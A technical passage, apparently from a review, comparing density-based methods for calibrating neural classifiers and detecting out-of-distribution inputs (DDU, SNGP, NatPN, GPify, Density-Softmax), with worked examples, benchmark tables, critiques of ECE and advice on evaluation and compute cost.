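2. Fit a Gaussian to the training features of each class. Unlike in the Mahalanobis method, each class has its own covariance matrix.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the density q(z) = Σ q(z | c) · q(c), summing over the classes c. Here q(c) is the share of training examples in class c.
4. Report q(z) together with the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

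A low density means the input is unfamiliar and the softmax is unreliable. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous. Temperature scaling can calibrate the softmax without affecting the density.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits and artificial images that could pass for more than one digit, to show why both softmax entropy and density are necessary. They used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but the clothing had entropies across the whole range. Density separated the clothing from the digits, but not the clear digits from the ambiguous ones.

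A single network's entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs because the network can still make confident predictions on them. Suppose two networks trained on the same street photographs classify a tram, and one gives "bus" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives "truck" 0.9. Their disagreement shows that the tram is unfamiliar, but either network alone would produce only a confident prediction.

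Class probabilities can also be computed from the Gaussians with Bayes' rule, without the softmax. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, tested this. Accuracy stayed at 95.9%, but the ECE was 4.1%, compared with 0.85% for a temperature-scaled softmax. Since 4.1% is also the error rate, the Gaussians must have given nearly every prediction, right or wrong, a confidence close to 1. This happens because densities in hundreds of dimensions differ by such large factors that one class almost always gets nearly all the probability.

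The AUROCs below are for a 28-layer residual network. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training data and OOD data | Softmax entropy | SNGP | DDU | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.944 | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.911 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.774 | 0.857 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

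DDU matches or beats the ensemble in three of the four rows with a single network. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network reached 0.71 with DDU and 0.51 with softmax entropy. This comparison favors DDU, because the ImageNet-O images were selected for being misclassified with high confidence by a standard network. DDU scored only 0.54 on VGG-16, which has no residual connections, against 0.59 for an ensemble of three. This fits the view that density works only if the features preserve enough information.

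Using a separate covariance matrix for each class helps except when the OOD images are house numbers. On ImageNet, each class has too few training images for its matrix to have an inverse, so the implementer must first add a small constant to the variances.

### A Gaussian process as the last layer

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) makes the prediction itself depend on the input's distance from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. SNGP's last layer, an approximate Gaussian process, predicts each logit and its variance.

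The Gaussian process treats two feature vectors a distance d apart as having a similarity of e^(−d²/2). As an input moves away from the training examples, its similarity to them approaches zero. The predicted logits then return to zero, and the variance v(x) rises to a maximum. The revised version, which Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, computes the probabilities as

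softmax(logits / √(1 + λ · v(x))), with λ = π/8 ≈ 0.39.

The square root acts as a temperature that rises with the variance. Suppose, to simplify, that all the training examples near an input lie at one point, where the logits are exactly (6, 2, 0), and that the maximum variance is 8:

| Distance | Predicted logits | Variance | Temperature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
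| 1 | (3.64, 1.21, 0) | 5.1 | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0.81, 0.27, 0) | 7.9 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| 3 | (0.07, 0.02, 0) | 8.0 | 2.03 | 0.34 |

The temperature never exceeds 2.04 in this example, so the shrinking logits do most of the work at larger distances.

An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row per training example, which is impractical for large datasets. SNGP instead computes 1,024 cosines of random combinations of the features, so it needs only a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. However, cosines do not fade with distance, so far from the data the logits fluctuate around zero instead of approaching it. Liu and colleagues saw such periodic artefacts in a one-dimensional test.

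The variance also depends on how confidently the network classifies the training examples, not only on their density. Each example reduces the variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the network's predicted probability for the class. An example with p = 0.99 therefore reduces it about 1/25 as much as one with p = 0.5, so a region full of confidently classified examples can look sparser than it is.

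The two papers disagree about which component matters. The table gives ECE on corrupted images:

| Version | CIFAR-10 (2020) | CIFAR-10 (2022) | CIFAR-100 (2022) | ImageNet (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.258 | 0.103 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.268 | 0.074 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.045 |

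Neither component helped on its own in the 2020 results, but in the 2022 results the Gaussian process alone was about as good as the full method. One likely reason is that the 2022 version fits the overall size of the variance on held-out in-distribution examples, which Liu and colleagues note works much like temperature scaling. They did not compare SNGP with a temperature-scaled plain network, so some of its calibration advantage may come from this fit rather than from its use of distance.

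AUROC is again the cleaner test of distance. The 2022 version raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC from 0.946 to 0.960 on house numbers and from 0.893 to 0.902 on CIFAR-100. The improvement was larger on text. In a language model trained to recognise 150 kinds of user request, SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting other requests from 0.897 to 0.969. The Gaussian process alone reached 0.941, so spectral normalisation clearly contributed here.

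### Mixing with equal probabilities

Liu and colleagues also derived the minimax strategy that Bui and Liu later used to justify Density-Softmax. In its general form, it gives each class the probability

w(x) · (softmax probability) + (1 − w(x)) · 1/C,

where C is the number of classes and w(x) is the probability that the input is in-distribution. SNGP only approximates this formula, but other methods use it directly.

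Mixing never changes the top class as long as w(x) is above zero. It also limits the confidence to w + (1 − w)/C, however large the logits are. With three classes and w = 0.1, the confidence cannot exceed 0.4. Multiplying logits of (60, 20, 0) by 0.1, as Density-Softmax would, still gives a confidence of 0.98. A mixture therefore does not need the density to fall faster than the logits grow, but choosing w is difficult.

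### Natural Posterior Network: counting imagined observations

In *Natural Posterior Network*, or NatPN, Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) derive the weight from a Bayesian update. The model starts with n₀ imagined observations, usually spread evenly over the classes. Each input then adds n(x) more, which follow the network's predicted probabilities. Averaging them all gives

w(x) = n(x) / (n(x) + n₀), with n(x) = N · p(z).

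Here p(z) is the density from a normalizing flow and N is a constant, the "certainty budget". A density must integrate to 1, so the counts over the whole feature space add up to N. Training raises the count around the training examples, so it must fall elsewhere.

Suppose n₀ = 3, with one imagined observation each for car, bus and truck, and the softmax gives "car" a probability of 0.98. The corrected confidence in "car" is 0.96 when n = 97, 0.66 when n = 3, and 0.35 when n = 0.1.

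The method needs a single pass and no OOD data. Charpentier and colleagues prove that it gives high uncertainty far from the training data, and report highly competitive calibration and OOD detection. Their network compresses the input to a small number of features, which avoids some of the scaling problems described for Density-Softmax. If the features follow a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions, a change of one standard deviation in log density multiplies n by about 9. With 640 features, the factor would be so large that w would be close to 0 or 1 for nearly every input.

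The user must also choose N and n₀. Only their ratio affects w, and it determines how much density an input needs for the softmax to get a large weight. In *Density-Regression*, Bui and Liu (2024) criticise NatPN for being sensitive to such choices.

### Two densities and a guarantee

In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) compare the density of the training data, p_in, with the density of a broad collection of other images, p_out:

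w(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)).

The constant λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs, set to 1. If both densities were correct, then by Bayes' rule w would be exactly the probability used in the minimax strategy.

Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians fitted to pixels, with distances adjusted for the way that pixel values vary together. Gaussian mixtures are crude models of images, but their behaviour far from the data is easy to control. The guarantee requires every Gaussian in p_out to be wider than every Gaussian in p_in. In one dimension, take a single Gaussian for each, both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 for p_in and 2 for p_out. At a distance r from the centre,

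p_in / p_out = 2 · e^(−3r²/8).

At r = 2 this ratio is 0.45, which gives w = 0.31. At r = 4 the ratio and w are both about 0.005. As r grows, the ratio approaches zero, so the prediction approaches equal probabilities even though the ReLU network's own confidence approaches 1. If p_out were the narrower distribution, w would approach 1 instead.

Meinke and Hein also derive an upper limit on the confidence within a whole neighbourhood of an input. In experiments, they started from noise images and found neighbourhoods where this limit was at most 1.1 times 1/C. They then searched the same neighbourhoods for images that other OOD methods would accept. Each of the other methods failed on at least one dataset.

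The guarantee covers noise and other inputs that are far from the training data in pixel space, but a photograph of a bicycle may not be far enough. For such images, the method relies mainly on training the classifier to give every class equal probability on the collection of other images. Meinke and Hein used 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020, so a new implementation needs a different collection.

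### GPify: converting the likelihood to a percentile

GPify, the method of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, uses a percentile as the weight. It compares the log-likelihood that a normalizing flow gives an input with those of a reference set. Pr(x) is the share of the reference set with a log-likelihood no higher than the input's. The reported confidence is

(top probability − 1/C) · Pr(x) + 1/C,

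which is the mixture formula for the top class with w = Pr(x). An input less likely than the entire reference set gets a confidence of 1/C. The percentile depends only on the order of the likelihoods, so it avoids the extreme multipliers that a raw likelihood can produce.

The reference set can be the flow's training examples or examples the flow generates from random Gaussian vectors. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues recommend using generated examples and tuning the standard deviation of the random vectors so that GPify separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

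They tested the method on the four networks from their comparison of flows with nearest neighbours, using the same new classes as OOD data. Each cell in the table gives three AUROCs: correct predictions against wrong ones, correct predictions against new classes, and all images of known classes against new classes. SIRC is a rival formula that also combines the softmax with another score. Its column shows the best of its seven versions for each test.

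| Network | Softmax | Flow | SIRC | GPify, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 0.897 / 0.865 / 0.799 | 0.809 / 0.870 / 0.827 | 0.902 / 0.875 / 0.810 | 0.905 / 0.945 / 0.939 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.876 / 0.838 / 0.759 | 0.822 / 0.822 / 0.758 | 0.879 / 0.843 / 0.772 | 0.878 / 0.838 / 0.758 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.833 / 0.808 / 0.725 | 0.859 / 0.854 / 0.764 | 0.844 / 0.823 / 0.738 | 0.862 / 0.849 / 0.759 |
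| Swin-B | 0.909 / 0.870 / 0.818 | 0.864 / 0.861 / 0.815 | 0.913 / 0.879 / 0.827 | 0.905 / 0.883 / 0.833 |

GPify beats SIRC in 8 of the 12 tests. It loses all three tests on EfficientNet, where it is no better than the softmax at detecting new classes, and it loses on Swin at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Several of the differences are below one percentage point, too small to mean much with only 1,000 test images from the known classes.

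The large gain on ResNet34 needs replication. The softmax and the flow score 0.80 and 0.83 at separating known from new classes, yet their combination scores 0.94. With the flow's training examples as the reference set, GPify scores only 0.84 on the same network. Nearest neighbours also had the implausible AUROC of 0.25 on this network. Excluding ResNet34, GPify wins five of nine tests.

### Why a percentile is not a calibrated weight

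Good ranking does not make GPify's output a calibrated confidence. If the reference set represents in-distribution data well, the percentiles of in-distribution inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of one half. A perfect 100-class model that gives every correct class a probability of 1 would then report an average confidence of

(1 − 0.01) · 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505.

Its accuracy is 1, so its ECE would be about 0.495. The plain softmax would have had an ECE of zero.

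Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues interpret GPify as the joint probability that the input comes from the training distribution and the classification is correct. But the percentile Pr(x) resembles a p-value. A value of 0.3 means that 30% of ordinary inputs are at least as unusual as this one, not that this input has a 30% chance of being in-distribution. They report no ECE, which they consider invalid when the test data include OOD inputs, but an ECE for in-distribution inputs alone would still have revealed this problem.

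The average percentile also depends heavily on the tuned standard deviation, which ranged from 0.96 to 2.33 across the four networks. If a flow fit 640 Gaussian features perfectly, ordinary inputs would have an average percentile of about 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.96. With 1.11, the average would be above 0.99, and GPify would be almost identical to the softmax.

One solution is to apply isotonic regression to GPify's output, using held-out examples. Another is to lower the confidence only for inputs with unusually low percentiles, for instance with w = min(1, Pr(x)/0.05). If the percentiles are evenly spread, 95% of in-distribution inputs keep their original confidence, and the perfect model's average confidence is about 0.975.

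### Numerical outputs

Density can also correct the confidence of a network that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. Such a network can output a mean and a variance, where a larger variance means less certainty. Density-Regression, by Bui and Liu, divides the variance by the density of the features and leaves the formula for the mean unchanged. Halving the density doubles the variance and makes the predicted range about 1.4 times as wide. Training follows the same order as in Density-Softmax.

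Bui and Liu trained a model on data from one weather station and tested it on data from another. Its calibration error was 0.23, compared with 0.58 for a plain network and 0.25 for an ensemble. However, the average predicted spread was 0.09 at both stations. On a wine-quality task, the spread was slightly smaller on the unfamiliar wines (1.07) than on the familiar ones (1.16). The density correction should have widened the predictions in both cases, so it probably doesn't explain the good calibration.

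In a third test, a model trained to estimate distances in indoor photographs processed outdoor driving scenes. The spread increased from 0.04 to 0.14, but the model was still very badly calibrated outdoors. Its calibration error was 20.7, compared with 0.08 indoors, although the ensemble (22.6) and NatPN (26.5) did worse.

### When two numbers are better than one

Separate numbers for ambiguity and unfamiliarity are useful when the two call for different actions. If a photograph might show a van or a small truck, a second photograph from another angle could settle the question. If it shows a bicycle and the classifier has no bicycle class, more photographs will not help, and someone needs to add the class. A user who sees only a confidence of 0.5 can't tell which action to take.

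Density can work better than softmax entropy for choosing which examples to label, because entropy is also high for ambiguous examples, and labelling those teaches the network little. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added five from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels when they selected the digits with the lowest density, but peaked at about 50% when they selected by softmax entropy.

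Reporting density and entropy separately also helps a person find the source of an error. In a test where a network assigned a class to every pixel of a photograph, entropy was high along the edges of objects, where the correct class is often unclear. In one photograph, the network misclassified a large patch, and density was low across all of it, but entropy was not high throughout.

A single number is better when a program must rank inputs or compare the expected loss from acting with that from waiting. DDU leaves the softmax overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't protect a program that reads only the confidence. DDU can flag a car at night as unusual, but it does not estimate how likely the prediction is to be right. A system can also use a calibrated confidence for automatic decisions and show a separate density score to the people who review those decisions.

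The table compares the designs for classifiers. "Far" means far in feature space, except for Meinke and Hein's method, where it means far in pixel space. If a method requires retraining, the new network may choose a different top class from the old one, even if the density correction itself preserves the order of the classes.

| Method | Can the correction change the top class? | Retraining? | Extra data | Equal probabilities far from the data? | Numbers |
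|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-Softmax | Yes, through the refit | Yes | None in the published algorithm | Yes, if density falls faster than logits grow | One |
| DAC | No | No | Held-out | No | One |
| DDU | No | Yes, for spectral normalisation | Held-out, for temperature scaling | No | Two |
| SNGP | Yes, through the new last layer | Yes | Held-out | Approximately | One |
| NatPN | No | Yes | No OOD data | Yes | One, with the count also available |
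| Meinke and Hein | No | Yes | OOD images | Yes, with an explicit distance | One |
| GPify | No | No | Held-out | Yes | One |

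## Measuring the benefit and the cost

A density correction is worth adding only if it beats temperature scaling, which costs almost nothing, and only if the improvement really comes from the density. A test that can show both goes in this order:

1. Divide the labelled data into one set for fitting temperatures and weights, one for choosing settings, and one for the final test.
2. Prepare at least three versions of the same network: raw, with temperature scaling, and with the density correction.
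3. Measure accuracy and calibration on in-distribution test images.
4. Repeat the measurements at each severity of covariate shift, and on at least one natural shift, such as a different camera.
5. Test new classes separately, near and far, with selective classification instead of ECE.
6. Shuffle the density scores among the inputs and repeat the measurements.
7. Record time, memory and training cost on the hardware that will run the system.

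Every version should be tested on the same held-out data, and the test images should not be used to choose settings. Bui and Liu compared six strengths of the gradient penalty on the CIFAR-10 test images and their corrupted versions, the same images they used for their main results. The strength they chose did not have the lowest ECE on corrupted images, so the comparison probably inflated their results very little. If choosing settings requires shifted images, researchers can tune on some corruptions, such as blur and noise, and test on others, such as fog and snow.

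### Calibration on the known classes

Giving every prediction the same confidence can produce an ECE of zero, so calibration tests need a second measure. The earlier classifier is right on 26 of 40 predictions in one group and 48 of 60 in another. A confidence of 0.74 for every prediction gives an ECE of zero, but so do confidences of 0.65 and 0.80 for the two groups, which are more informative. The average squared difference between confidence and outcome, a simple form of the Brier score, is 0.187 for the separate confidences and 0.192 for the constant one, where lower is better. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE, which also depends on the choice of bins, as a secondary one.

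Good calibration on clean images only weakly predicts calibration under shift, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an 18-layer residual network had an ECE of 0.034 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.323 at the strongest level of corruption, where its accuracy was 56%. Averaging ECE over all severities would hide most of that range.

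Calculating a single ECE over all severities is worse than averaging the ECE of each severity, because errors can cancel. If a correction leaves clean images underconfident by 0.05 and an equal number of corrupted ones overconfident by 0.05, and both fall in the same confidence bin, the combined ECE is zero. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy for each severity also helps, since ECE does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

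Reporting clean and shifted results side by side also shows the trade-off between them, which Roschewitz and colleagues saw on five of their eight datasets. How much it matters depends on how often shifted inputs arrive. For example, with VGG16, Density-Aware Calibration gained 3.83 percentage points on the most corrupted images and lost 0.45 points on clean ones, which is a net gain only if more than about one image in ten is that badly corrupted.

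### Why ECE misleads on unknown classes

Images of new classes have no valid label, as *Calibration in One Go* (2026) notes, so the classifier's accuracy on them is zero. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues argue that ECE is "entirely invalid" for these images, because any confidence above zero counts as error. On a test set made up only of new classes, ECE is the average confidence. For a classifier with C classes, it cannot fall below 1/C, which is the confidence when every class gets equal probability.

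Mixing known and unknown classes causes a more serious problem. Suppose the street classifier sees 100 photographs of vehicles, of which it gets 80 right, and 100 photographs of bicycles:

| Classifier | Confidence on vehicles | Confidence on bicycles | ECE on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Separating | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The first classifier has a perfect ECE because its confidence is always 0.40 and 80 of its 200 predictions are right, but a constant confidence is useless for spotting bicycles. The second classifier's confidence separates the bicycles perfectly, yet its ECE is worse. The first classifier's perfect ECE also depends on the proportion of bicycles. With only 11 bicycles, 80 of 111 predictions (72%) would be right, and a confidence of 0.40 would be far too low.

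"Entirely invalid" is still a little strong. A confidence that matched the overall chance of being right would be meaningful if the share of new classes in deployment were known and stable, though in practice that share is rarely known.

### Selective classification with unknown inputs

In selective classification, the system accepts a prediction if a score is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise, perhaps by passing the input to a person. The score only has to put the inputs in a good order, so new classes cause no difficulty. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, give each accepted prediction one of three costs:

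- 0 if the input belongs to a known class and the prediction is right
- β if the input belongs to a known class and the prediction is wrong
- 1 − β if the input belongs to a new class

Selective risk is the average loss on the predictions that the system accepts. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and a stricter threshold normally lowers both.

Suppose the street classifier accepts 750 photographs, of which 700 are correctly classified vehicles, 20 are misclassified vehicles and 30 are bicycles. If the user sets β = 0.5, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad, the selective risk is (20 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.5) / 750 = 0.033. If the user sets β = 0.25, which treats accepting a bicycle as three times as bad as misclassifying a vehicle, it is (20 × 0.25 + 30 × 0.75) / 750 = 0.037. The risk also depends on how many bicycles turn up, which the user has little control over.

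It's therefore best to report two AUROCs: one for separating right predictions from wrong ones on known classes, and one for separating right predictions from new classes. Neither depends on the mix. The AUROC for separating right predictions from everything that should be rejected is their average, weighted by the number of wrong predictions and the number of new-class inputs. Take two scores and 90 wrong predictions:

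| Score | Right against wrong | Right against new classes | Combined, 100 new-class inputs | Combined, 500 new-class inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

With 100 new-class inputs, the two scores are almost equal, with A ahead in the third decimal place. With 500, B is clearly better. A single published figure for a mixed test set is therefore a poor guide to performance in a deployment with a different mix.

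The ordinary OOD detection test compares new classes with all in-distribution inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. A detector can do better on this test by rating those misclassified inputs as more familiar, which is harmful if the aim is to reject mistakes. Xia and Bouganis found this when they compared softmax confidence with the energy score, which uses the raw logits, on a 50-layer residual network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. With wildlife photographs as OOD data, energy was the better detector, but it was no better at separating the wildlife from correct predictions. Its advantage came from giving wrong predictions scores closer to those of correct ones.

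Their explanation is that training fits the softmax to the probability of each class, so softmax confidence should be a good guide to whether a prediction is right. A score that ignores those probabilities gives up that information. Their own method, SIRC, is designed to keep it. It starts from the doubt, 1 minus the softmax confidence, and multiplies it by

1 + e^(−(s − a)/σ), with a = μ − 3σ.

Here s is a feature-based score that tends to be lower for OOD inputs, with mean μ and standard deviation σ on in-distribution data. For a photograph with a confidence of 0.95, the doubt of 0.05 becomes 0.052 if s is average, 0.10 if s is three standard deviations below average, and 1.05 if s is six below. Ordinary inputs keep nearly the same order as under the softmax, and only very unusual ones move far down the ranking.

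### Density as a guide to mistakes

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Postels, Segu and colleagues, compares six single-pass methods with softmax entropy, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions made with random units switched off. The single-pass methods were competitive at detecting OOD inputs, but most were poor at detecting the network's mistakes under covariate shift.

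The table gives AUROCs for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. In the last two columns, the network assigns a class to every pixel. The simulated scenes get darker and rainier than the training scenes. MIR fits Gaussians to the features of a network that also learns to reconstruct its input.

| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street photographs | Simulated driving |
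|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat the softmax consistently. It was also the only one that took its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities. In simulated driving, however, SNGP and the softmax were practically equal, and DDU's density did worse than guessing.

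They call this property calibration, but the test measures ranking rather than ECE because most of the methods do not produce probabilities. The test is also an easy one for density, because it combines clean images with all severities of a corruption. A score could do fairly well just by recognising severe corruption, where mistakes are more common.

DDU reports density alongside the softmax instead of combining the two, so these results are evidence only against using density alone to predict mistakes. A correction that combines density with the softmax might still work, and the six methods included neither Density-Softmax nor Density-Aware Calibration.

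A newer benchmark covers both cases. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 20 scores on ImageNet classifiers under 77 shifts: 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, a set of unusually difficult photographs, and a set of drawings and other renditions. The table shows the average AUROC for right against wrong:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
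| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| SIRC, best version | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On the first two networks, nearest-neighbour distance was close to guessing. Shin and Kim argue that most feature distances measure how well an input fits its class, which the softmax already captures. Their method, CANARY, tries to isolate what the softmax leaves out:

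1. Remove the 512 directions in which the training features vary most.
2. In what remains, measure the distance to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class, using only training examples that the network classified correctly.
3. Convert the distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles.
4. Add their logarithms, with a weight fitted on clean validation images.

The fitted weight on the softmax was between 0.70 and 0.95, so the distance had a minor role. Across five networks, CANARY matched or beat the softmax in 379 of 385 tests by AUROC, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The gains were small, averaging less than 0.01 for each network in the table, and were larger for networks whose softmax confidence was a poorer guide. This agrees with Xiong and colleagues' finding that distance contains some information about errors beyond the confidence, but it suggests that a density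 correction can improve the ranking of known-class predictions only slightly.

New classes offer more room. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if it passes two thresholds, one on the softmax confidence and one on an OOD score. They count accepted OOD inputs as errors and average the error rate over all levels of coverage, where coverage is the share of in-distribution inputs accepted. Adding a nearest-neighbour score to the softmax changed this average as follows:

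| Training data and network | OOD data | Softmax alone | With nearest neighbours | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | near | 20.2% | 19.7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | far | 36.8% | 33.5% | 9% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | near | 24.1% | 22.9% | 5% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | far | 9.8% | 7.9% | 19% |

The nearest-neighbour score helped more with far-OOD inputs than with near-OOD ones on both networks. These figures are optimistic because, at each level of coverage, the measure uses whichever pair of thresholds gives the lowest error on the test data, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. The researchers also used OOD examples to choose each score's settings.

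In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 images as OOD data, then applied them to handwritten digits. Their second score was based on logits instead of nearest neighbours. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of known-class images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. The softmax threshold alone gave 24.4, and the two thresholds together gave 26.0. Thresholds chosen on the digits themselves would have given 27.2 and 31.9. The second score therefore added 1.6 points instead of a possible 4.7, because the OOD inputs were of a different kind from those used to set the thresholds.

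Ensembles remain a strong competitor. At the strongest corruption in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, an ensemble had an ECE of 0.206, compared with 0.323 for a single network. Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging three networks improved calibration under natural shifts whichever calibration method they used. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked better on shifted images, but applying it after averaging worked better on in-distribution images.

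### The shuffling control

The shuffling test suggested earlier for Density-Softmax works for any density correction. The proof that Density-Softmax reduces ECE can't replace this test, because the proof would also hold for random multipliers between 0 and 1.

To separate the effect of density from that of lower average confidence:

1. Compute the multiplier or temperature for every test image, clean and shifted together.
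2. Reassign these values to the images at random.
3. Recompute the confidences and all the measures, and average over many random assignments.

Suppose a two-class network gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. It is right on 95% of clean images and 75% of an equal number of corrupted ones. A perfect density correction multiplies the logits by 1 for the clean images and by 0.37 for the corrupted ones, which lowers the confidence on the corrupted images to 0.75. Shuffling the multipliers across all the images leaves half of each group with a confidence of 0.95 and the other half with 0.75.

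| Version | ECE on clean images | ECE on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.20 |
| Density correction | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled correction | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Half of the improvement on the corrupted images remains after shuffling, which means this half came from lower average confidence. The harm from lowering confidence appears only on the clean images, so a test on corrupted images alone can be misleading.

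Shuffling the densities only among images with the same corruption and severity gives a finer test. If the improvement remains after this shuffle but not after the full one, the density shows that a group of images is corrupted but not which of them the network is likely to get wrong. That can still be useful when the shift is unexpected. If shifted images are available in advance, a separate temperature for each condition would work as well.

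For Density-Aware Calibration, shuffling the distances should come after fitting the weights. Shuffling them before fitting would reduce the method to temperature scaling. That comparison is useful, but it does not capture the drop in average confidence when shifted images have larger distances.

There is reason to suspect that the control would matter for Density-Softmax. When Bui and Liu left out the refit of the last layer, with the strongest gradient penalty, ECE rose only from 0.015 to 0.017 on clean images and from 0.039 to 0.041 on corrupted ones. Without the refit, very small multipliers would have ruined the calibration on clean images, so the multipliers there must have been fairly close to 1. That fits the narrow range that their scaling settings seem to imply, which would leave little for the density to contribute.

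### Time and memory per prediction

Bui and Liu measured the size and speed of each method with a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, using one RTX A5000 graphics card:

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Reported time per image (ms) | Time relative to plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 36.50 | 518 | 1.00 |
| Density-Softmax | 36.58 | 521 | 1.005 |
| NatPN | 36.58 | 601 | 1.16 |
| SNGP | 37.50 | 916 | 1.77 |
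| DDU | 37.60 | 954 | 1.84 |
| Ensemble of four | 145.99 | 1,520 | 2.93 |

The network alone can't take half a second per image. It needs roughly 10 billion arithmetic operations for one small photograph, and this card can do more than 20 trillion per second. The times may be for whole batches, or include a lot of overhead. The ratios are more useful, although overhead affects them too. Running four networks one after another should take four times as long as running one, but here it took 2.93 times as long, so both times probably include the same fixed overhead, or the four networks ran partly in parallel.

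Density-Softmax clearly adds little overhead. Its flow adds about 80,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, and the reported times on ImageNet are nearly identical with and without the method (299.90 ms against 299.81 ms). Its speed advantage over SNGP and DDU is less certain. Bui and Liu attribute part of SNGP's delay to spectral normalisation, which DDU also uses. But the weights are fixed after training, so an implementation can normalise them once and save the result. The remaining extra computation would come from SNGP's last layer or DDU's Gaussians.

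Nearest-neighbour methods use more memory. Storing 2,048 features from one layer for each ImageNet training image takes about 10.5 GB, or about 105 MB with the 1% sample that Tomani and colleagues used. Density-Aware Calibration needs such a store for every layer it uses, though earlier layers are usually narrower. For a 152-layer residual network, storing six layers with 64, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 1,000 numbers per image would take about 25 GB in full, or 250 MB with the sample. Even the sample is about as large as the network itself, which has some 60 million parameters.

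The sample also makes the search faster. Comparing one image with all 1.28 million stored vectors takes about 2.6 billion multiplications in the widest layer, more than half the number a 50-layer residual network uses to classify the image. With the 1% sample, it takes 26 million. CANARY saves time by searching only the examples of the predicted class. Shin and Kim report about 0.6 GB of storage for ImageNet and an extra 50 microseconds per image, or under 2 microseconds when processing images in batches.

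A class-wise Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix needs much less space. A thousand class means and one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix take about 25 MB, however many training images there are. Bui and Liu include matrix inversion in the Mahalanobis method's computation at prediction time, but an implementation can compute the inverse once and store it.

### Training cost

Density-Softmax trains in three stages, and the first takes much more compute than the other two because of its gradient penalty. Each step computes the derivative of the features with respect to the pixels, then differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights, which takes more time and memory than ordinary training. Trying several penalty strengths multiplies the training time, since each one requires training the whole network again. The other two stages, fitting the flow and refitting the last layer, take little compute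 because neither sends gradients back through the rest of the network.

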